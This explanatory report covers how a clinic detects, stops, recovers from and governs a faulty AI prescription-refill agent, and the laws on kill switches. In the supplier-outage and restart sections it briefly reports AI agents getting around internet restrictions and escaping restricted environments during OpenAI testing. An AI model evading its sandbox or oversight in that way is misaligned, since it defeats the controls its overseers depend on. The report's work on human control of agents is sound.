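The clinic first needs a complete list of the agent's actions, and it shouldn't rely on the agent for it. The gateway's log has 150 approvals, and the EHR's audit log has 150 chart entries from the same requests. The pharmacy network's log has 144 prescriptions. The other six are in the outgoing queue, which the kill switch froze. If the clinic shifted traffic gradually, both versions of the agent may have been running at the same time, so staff should search by version number as well as by time.

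Next, staff have to find the renewals that were wrong. Ordinary software can compare the month-old copy with the live charts and list the patients whose drugs, doses, allergies, diagnoses or relevant test results have changed. That leaves 40 charts to read. A pharmacist and a nurse can split them and finish in an hour, at three minutes per chart, and they find 15 bad renewals. For the other 110 patients, the agent had the same relevant information that the live chart would have given it, so those renewals are about as reliable as its usual work. Staff can check a sample of them the next day.

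Canceling all 150 at 15:00 would be quicker, but 135 patients would lose a renewal they needed. As with blocking rules, canceling everything is worthwhile only if a bad renewal does more than nine times as much harm as a canceled good one. That may be true of blood thinners, so the clinic could ask pharmacies to hold those while the pharmacist reads the charts.

The table sorts the renewals by how far they had gone.

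| State at 15:00 | Renewals | Wrong | Compensating action | Responsible | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsent | 6 | 1 | Return all six to a nurse to process again | Nurse | Same day |
| Sent, not dispensed | 84 | 8 | Cancel, and phone the pharmacy to confirm | Clinic pharmacist | Within an hour of finding the error |
| Dispensed, not taken | 42 | 4 | Tell the patient not to take the drug | Nurse, with the pharmacist | Before the next dose |
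| Taken | 18 | 2 | Assess the patient, and arrange tests or emergency care | Patient's doctor | Immediately |

Staff should start with the patients who have taken a wrong drug, but the logs can't identify them. Pharmacy records show whether a patient has collected the tablets, but not whether they have taken any. A nurse therefore has to call all six patients in the last two groups, starting with those whose drugs are most dangerous, without waiting for colleagues to finish reading the other charts.

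One of the two patients who took the wrong medication took her old dose of warfarin, which her doctor had halved the week before. She needs advice that day on her next dose, and possibly a blood test. The other took a blood-pressure tablet that his doctor had stopped because it made him faint. He may need only a blood-pressure check and someone to stay with him. The nurse also needs a plan in case nobody answers the phone, such as calling an emergency contact.

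Canceling a prescription isn't always enough. Suppose the doctor had stopped the drug in ten of the 15 cases and changed the dose in the other five. Those five patients still need treatment, so a doctor should send the correct prescription at the same time as the cancellation. If the wrong prescription included refills, staff have to cancel those too, even if the patient has already collected the first supply.

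Finally, someone has to correct the chart entries for all 15 patients and record that staff have reviewed the other renewals. Each of the 150 renewals should end up with an outcome and the name of the person who decided it.

### Who does the work while the agent is off

Another 50 requests will arrive between 15:00 and 17:00, and handling them at three minutes each will take two and a half hours of staff time. Reading the 40 charts will take another two hours, and calling eight pharmacies and six patients at ten minutes a call will take about two hours and 20 minutes. The clinic needs four people to finish these nearly seven hours of work in the two hours left in the day.

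If it has only three, it can postpone requests from patients with at least a week's supply left. If 35 of the 50 can wait, the total falls to about five hours. The clinic can identify these patients from the date and size of their last supply, provided it uses the live chart.

On a full day, 200 requests take ten hours of staff time at three minutes each, or nearly 17 at five minutes. If a nurse can spend six hours a day on renewals, the clinic needs two or three nurses. Doctors also need time to sign any renewals that nurses can't approve under the clinic's standing instructions. If staff can process only 150 requests a day, the backlog reaches 250 after one working week, which is more than a full day's requests.

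A fallback procedure, which sets out how work gets done while the agent is off, should name the people who will do it. *Implementing AI in Healthcare*, a playbook from the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), recommends rollback procedures, fallback logic and on-call staff from clinical informatics, IT and analytics. Those staff can diagnose the agent, but handling the refill queue also requires a nurse, a pharmacist and a doctor. If the clinic has reassigned the nurses who used to handle renewals, it may have nobody to take over that work.

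Staff can also lose the skill. A nurse who hasn't handled a renewal for a year will probably be slower and may have forgotten which drugs need a blood test. The written instructions may also be out of date if rule changes since the launch went only into the agent's prompt, so the clinic should update the prompt and the instructions together.

One solution is to keep sending a tenth of the requests to staff. That is 20 a day, or two or three for each of eight nurses, and takes about an hour in total. The clinic gives up a tenth of the labor savings it hoped for, but the nurses keep using the instructions, and the clinic can compare their decisions with the agent's.

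Hospitals already plan for EHR outages. They keep paper order forms and read-only copies of charts, and staff enter the paper records into the EHR once it is back. As hospitals do, the clinic can name someone to lead the response, practice regularly, and check afterward that no order is missing or was sent twice. An agent outage is easier in one respect, because staff can still use the live chart, but it is harder to notice. Requests can sit unseen in a stopped agent's queue unless the system alerts staff.

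If the EHR goes down, the refill agent should stop too. If it switched to the read-only copy, it would renew prescriptions from outdated information, as in the six-hour example.

### When the supplier cuts off the model

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers that day. It couldn't reliably check every user's nationality in real time, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026).

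Fable 5 returned on July 1, about 18 days later. Customers were affected, but neither account mentions a hospital or clinic losing a service. Few healthcare services may have depended on the model, because Anthropic had released it only three days before the order. A clinic that put new models through a three-week silent trial would not yet have used it for real prescriptions. Anthropic's other models also stayed available, so a product that still used an older one could keep working.

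The same interruption to an established model would be much harder on a clinic. The suspension lasted 12 weekdays, so at 200 requests a day, the refill agent would have left staff 2,400 requests, or 120 hours of work at three minutes each. Anthropic couldn't tell customers when access would return, so a clinic would have had to staff the queue without knowing for how long. Buying the model through a second company might not have helped, because access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft also had to be restored, according to The Tech Portal.

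When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had left the core model unchanged but added a filter for prompts linked to the security problem behind the order. Requests that trigger the filter go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A customer can therefore ask for one model and get an answer from another, although a prescription renewal is unlikely to trigger a filter for hacking. A clinic should record which model handled each request and retest the agent after a suspension, even if the model's name is the same.

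In September, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. An agent had gotten around restrictions on its internet access during a training run on September 20. Inference means running a model to get answers, which a refill agent does with tools, so the wording could have covered customers' agents.

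The pause seems to have applied only inside OpenAI. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed training and "internal inference" on October 1. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie un model de inteligență artificială low-cost* (in Romanian) reports that OpenAI announced a new model and an always-on personal agent at its developer conference during the pause. None of these reports describes customers losing access or any effect on health services, though none quotes OpenAI as ruling out either.

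More interruptions are likely. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again. A bill introduced in Congress in July would let the federal government shut down or throttle AI models. Throttling could also disrupt a clinic. If the refill agent could process only eight requests an hour instead of 25, staff would have to take over about two-thirds of the work, even though every dashboard might still show the agent as running.

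Gartner's *First Take*, the consultancy's response to the bill, warns that agents tied directly to one supplier's model will stop working when the supplier's service stops. It recommends a layer of software between the agent and the model that lets companies swap models. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes security vendors who advise companies to list every process that depends on a model and to find alternatives. Such a list would be useful to a clinic, which may not know which model its refill vendor uses.

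Swapping models is riskier in healthcare than this advice suggests, because the refill agent with a new model is a new version that nobody has tested. An automatic switch at 5:21 on a Friday would turn a supply problem into a safety problem. The clinic could instead test a second model in a silent trial in advance, and retest it whenever either supplier makes a change. If it can't do that, the backup model should only draft renewals, and staff should check each one in full. Drafts may still save some time, but the clinic should plan its staffing as if they save none.

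### Turning the agent back on

After a stop, the clinic is under pressure to restart the agent quickly, especially if staff are working late to clear the queue, so it should set its conditions for restarting before the agent goes live.

The first condition is that someone can explain the fault. In the six-hour example, an engineer should be able to run the day's requests through the faulty version in a test system and get the same 15 bad renewals. Having the agent read the live charts should then correct all 15. If that corrects only 12, there is a second fault, and the agent should stay off.

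The second is that staff have finished correcting the charts. The agent reads the medication list before each renewal, so a wrong entry it left there on Tuesday could lead it to renew the same drug next month. The mistake would be hard to detect later, because the agent would be following the rules and reading the live chart.

Staff should also check the backlog before restarting the agent. Some patients with queued requests will have called the clinic and received their drug from a nurse, and the agent may send them a second prescription if it processes those requests. Staff should close these first, then either finish the rest themselves or release them slowly, under the gateway's hourly limit.

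The fix then needs a test that goes beyond the original fault. OpenAI's September pause is an example, although it concerned research systems. Before resuming, the company required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to carry out further attacks on its own defenses. In those tests, its agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet. Checking only the original gap would have missed these flaws. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved in the incident.

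Outside confirmation of a fix is harder to get. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A clinic faces the same problem when a vendor reports that a fault is fixed. The clinic can at least rerun its own saved requests, including the 150 from that Tuesday. It can also disconnect the live chart in a test system and check that the agent stops instead of finding another copy.

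The agent should return at a lower stage than the one it left, which here means drafting for approval. The early drafts can show quickly whether the old fault remains. It made 10% of renewals wrong, so if it were still there, the chance of 30 correct drafts in a row would be

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%

Checking thirty drafts takes little more than an hour, provided reviewers compare each one with the live chart, but it tests only for the fault the clinic already knows about. A week of drafts, about 1,000, with no serious errors would put the upper bound on the serious error rate at 0.3%. If the cause was a wrong setting that staff have found and corrected, a week is probably enough, because most of the evidence from the original tests still applies. If the cause was a change to the model, the agent should go through the longer sequence for a new version.

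When the agent starts sending prescriptions again, staff should review every renewal within an hour for the first week. They should also keep the four people from Tuesday's response on call, since a second stop would require the same work again. If the agent fails again in the same way, the clinic's explanation was wrong or incomplete, and the agent should return to a silent trial.

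## Who has the authority and the duty to stop a clinical agent?

In the six-hour example, a nurse pressed the kill switch as soon as a pharmacist called. She could do so because the clinic had already given her that authority. No law required the clinic to do this, and in most places the organization still decides who may stop an agent.

### Stopping at 3 a.m.

A nurse should be able to stop the refill agent without asking anyone. Suppose the agent also works overnight, handling about five requests an hour, and at 3:00 a.m. a nurse notices that it has renewed two drugs that doctors had stopped. If she stops it and the renewals have an innocent explanation, 25 requests wait until staff arrive at 8:00, and the staff spend 75 minutes on them. If the agent is faulty and she has to wait until 8:00 for a manager's permission to stop it, it handles those 25 requests with the fault.

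Restarting the agent takes more knowledge. The nurse needs only a reasonable suspicion to stop it, but whoever restarts it has to check the restart conditions in the previous section. Nobody on a night shift is likely to know enough to do that. The clinic might divide the two powers like this:

| Who | What they may stop alone | May they restart it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse, pharmacist or doctor on shift | The refill agent's sending and recording | No |
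| On-call engineer | Any agent, or all of them | No |
| Automatic monitor | The actions its trigger covers | No |
| Vendor | Its product, at every customer | Only with the clinic's written agreement |
| Medical director and technical lead | Any agent, or all of them | Yes, if both agree |

If the medical director is asleep, the agent stays off until morning, which is acceptable for renewals as long as someone handles the urgent ones. But anyone who stops an agent that controls a patient's treatment from minute to minute must also be able to take over the treatment.

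The clinic should promise in writing not to discipline anyone for a mistaken stop made in good faith. A nurse who has to defend a mistaken stop to her manager will wait longer next time, and so will colleagues who hear about it.

### What the contract has to settle

A clinic can authorize its nurse to stop an agent but have no way to stop it, particularly if the vendor hosts the agent. The contract should give the clinic an off switch that works without the vendor's help, and a maximum stopping time that the clinic can check in a drill. It should also say that using the switch doesn't breach the contract. If the clinic has committed to a minimum number of renewals a month, every hour with the agent off could cost it money, and knowing this could make the nurse reluctant to use the switch.

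The vendor has to give the clinic enough notice of a model change to test it. Two weeks' notice gives the clinic ten working days, but repeating the silent trial and the drafting stage in full takes 32. An urgent security fix can't wait that long, so the contract could let the vendor install one immediately if the agent is limited to drafting until the clinic has tested the fix.

The clinic also needs to see the logs as the agent writes them, because staff handling a problem at 3 a.m. can't wait a week for a copy. The contract should cover the prompt and model version behind each action and let the clinic keep the logs after the contract ends, because a patient may sue years later. It should also require the vendor to report faults found at other customers and pass on any warning from its model supplier, since the clinic has no contract with that supplier and may not otherwise hear from it.

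A small clinic will struggle to get all of this from a large vendor. If it can get only one thing, the off switch matters most, because the clinic can then respond to a bad model update or a missing log by turning the agent off.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit requirement for a switch, but that requirement doesn't apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The provider, usually the vendor, must design the system to allow this.

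Article 26 requires the deployer, here the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A night nurse who needs permission to stop an agent would probably not qualify. If the hospital has reason to think the system may present a risk to health even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. This duty applies even if nobody has proved what is wrong with the agent.

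The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the wording of Article 26. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the rules will apply from August 2, 2028, to AI embedded in products such as medical devices, and from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and access to essential services.

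An agent that decides whether a patient should stay on a drug would probably count as a medical device that needs outside assessment, so the 2028 date would apply. The list for 2027 includes systems that triage emergency patients, so a hospital could face the 2027 date first. An agent that only reschedules appointments probably falls under neither. There is also a grace period for systems already on the market, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus clarified who benefits from it. An older agent may not have to follow the new rules until its design changes significantly.

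The requirement for a stop button could still change before 2028. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess medical devices, notes that medical devices remain in Section A of the Act's Annex I, so the Act's requirements apply to them directly. But the Omnibus lets the European Commission limit some requirements where product law already gives equal or better protection, and the Commission must specify these cases by August 2, 2027. It can limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so the hospital's duty to suspend use looks more secure than the vendor's duty to supply the button.

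Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that a separate revision of the medical-device rules, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, would make those rules the main framework for medical AI. If the revision moved devices to Section B, Articles 14 and 26 would not apply to them directly, and any stop requirement would have to come from device law.

Under Article 25, a hospital that turns a general-purpose office agent into a high-risk one can become its provider, and would then have to build the stop mechanism itself. The original vendor must normally help, including by disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. A hospital could overlook this restriction in the terms of service and discover it only when it asks for help.

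The Omnibus also requires a high-risk system's provider and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and assistance the provider needs. A hospital that only uses the system isn't a party to that agreement, so it should ask the provider what the agreement says about model changes and suspensions.

Hospitals that use AI must already take steps to support their staff's understanding of it, although the Omnibus says they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. Teaching night staff where the kill switch is would be a sensible first step.

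### The United States

The main American regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose powers depend on whether an agent is a medical device. Software intended to diagnose or treat disease generally counts as one, but Congress has excluded administrative software and some decision support. The decision-support exclusion covers only software that supports a clinician who can independently review the basis for its recommendation. A refill agent that drafts renewals and shows its reasons might qualify, but it is much harder for one that sends prescriptions on its own to do so, because no clinician reviews anything before it acts. However, the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's pilots, so vendors can't easily predict what it will do about similar agents elsewhere.

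A manufacturer whose software is a medical device can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them, and changes that follow it don't need a new application. A vendor could use one for routine updates to an agent's rules. If the model supplier retires a version and the replacement falls outside the plan, the vendor may need to apply again.

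When a manufacturer fixes or withdraws a device to reduce a risk to health, it generally has to tell the FDA within ten working days. Most recalls are voluntary, but if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, the FDA can order the manufacturer to stop distributing it and to tell hospitals to stop using it. This order is the closest thing to a kill switch in federal device law, but each hospital still has to turn the software off itself after being notified. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Doctors' offices are exempt, and the refill clinic might count as one.

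The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued guidance on AI in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. They ask hospitals to set up governance for AI, monitor its performance after deployment and report safety events confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, and a hospital can ignore it without losing its accreditation.

### England

England has two clinical risk standards for health software, which NHS England has been reviewing. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organizations that deploy their products. Both standards require the organization to appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer and to keep a log of hazards and the measures that control them. DCB0160 also covers changes to a system and its retirement.

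A hospital using the refill agent would list "renews a drug that a doctor has stopped" as a hazard. If it named the kill switch as a control, it would need evidence that the switch works, and a drill is the obvious way to get it. But the standards don't require the hospital to use a kill switch as a control. It could rely on a doctor's signature instead, despite the weaknesses of approval described earlier.

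NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations, relies on the same two standards. An agent that sends prescriptions raises harder questions than a scribe, including who may stop it overnight.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the U.S. House bill behind the previous section's warnings about supplier shutdowns, would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop their models, cut off particular users and shut a system down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a serious incident.

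The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It applies only to companies that offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Hospitals are unlikely to meet those conditions. But the definition includes companies that run a product incorporating such a model, so it could eventually cover a very large EHR vendor as well as the model's developer.

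Hospitals are more likely to be affected as customers. The department could order a supplier to suspend a single account that the department considers a risk. If a refill vendor serves all its clinics through one account, that order would switch off the agent at every clinic, even if only one clinic's use had caused concern.

The bill takes dependent customers into account, but weakly. When the department writes the rules, it must consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup system or an earlier version. The section on emergency orders requires only that the action be proportionate to the incident. The company must notify users "to the extent practicable", and the bill doesn't require notice before the shutdown.

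Only the company can appeal. It has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, the department has five days to decide, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If both use all their time, the appeal takes a week. The refill clinic would receive 1,000 requests in that week, which would take staff 50 hours at three minutes each.

The bill defines an incident broadly. The definition includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its operator didn't intend. One example is an AI system acting against instructions in a "high-stakes context". Read literally, that might describe a refill agent that breaks a rule against renewing stopped drugs. The department would probably not shut down a national model over this, but the bill doesn't clearly rule it out.

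Supporters argue that the government needs this authority because the alternative, relying on existing law, is worse. A press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" in June to shut down two Anthropic models. Rozenshtein (2026), a legal analysis published three days after that order, called its practical effect a global kill switch and its legal authority plausible. The government can therefore already cut off a hospital's model in some circumstances. The bill would at least add notice to users, a proportionality test and deadlines for review, all of which would help hospitals.

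Opponents doubt that the power would work as intended. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who thinks the government is very unlikely to use the power quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He also warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the federal standard and do no more. Something similar could happen in healthcare if vendors answered questions about a clinic's off switch by pointing to the model supplier's, even though shutting down the model wouldn't stop prescriptions already in the outgoing queue.

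An opinion article in CyberScoop, *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, argues that a mandatory kill switch is a built-in point of failure that attackers will try to exploit. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with guaranteed government access, in which researchers found a serious flaw the following year. The comparison is weaker for models that run on the supplier's own servers, because the supplier can already turn those off, as Anthropic did within hours in June. The article's point about testing is stronger, because the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach that preceded the bill, at the AI platform Hugging Face, began inside a test.

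TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the question of whether businesses could keep operating through a shutdown, which is the concern closest to a hospital's. A hospital's ability to keep operating depends mostly on its fallback procedure.

The bill, which Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on July 23, is not law. Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends in early January, after which someone would have to reintroduce it. In the next Congress, Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House his party controls, which should help, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any AI law as uncertain under divided government.

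### Where no rule requires a tested switch

| Rule | Does it bind a hospital or its vendor in December 2026? | Must the hospital test a switch? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Not yet | No, although the vendor must test the system before selling it |
| FDA device rules | Yes, if the agent is a device | No |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Yes, in England | Only in effect, if its safety case relies on one |
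| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | No, it is voluntary | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No, it is a bill | No, the switch would belong to the AI company |

An American hospital could therefore let an agent send prescriptions without first testing whether it can turn the agent off. State law, a contract or an insurer might require more, and Utah can end its pilots at any time.

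### When a known fault keeps running

A hospital can be sued even where no specific rule applies. Under ordinary negligence law, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and ignoring a known danger is hard to defend. There is little case law on AI agents, so what follows applies general principles and may not hold in every state or country.

Suppose that in the six-hour example a pharmacist first reported the fault at 10:00, but the clinic didn't stop the agent until 15:00. The agent would have approved about 25 renewals before the report and 125 after it. With 10% wrong, two or three patients would have received a bad renewal before the clinic knew of the problem, and 12 or 13 afterward. The later group would have much stronger claims, and the time of the pharmacist's report would be central to each claim.

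The clinic is the most exposed to liability, because it had the report of the fault and controlled the agent's access to the EHR. A doctor who kept signing the agent's drafts after hearing of the fault could also be liable, as could a vendor that had learned of the same fault from another customer and said nothing. A liability cap in the vendor's contract limits what the clinic can recover from the vendor, but it usually doesn't bind a patient who never signed the contract. The model supplier is harder to hold liable unless it knew how the vendor was using its model.

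European vendors also risk product-liability claims. Revised EU rules treat software as a product and cover products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured patient will have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the vendor was careless. Once Article 26 applies, a hospital that fails to suspend a dangerous system could face a fine.

Warning emails and monitor-only logs can become evidence of what the clinic knew. An unread email saying that the agent had breached a rule 40 times could badly damage the clinic's case in court. But a clinic that runs a prescribing agent without checking it could be negligent for that reason alone, so it can't safely avoid the problem by not monitoring. It would do better to name a person who must respond to each warning, with a deadline and the authority to stop the agent. The clinic also has to give that person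 time to do the job. If it makes a night nurse responsible for an agent while she cares for a full ward, she may be blamed for warnings she had no time to act on.
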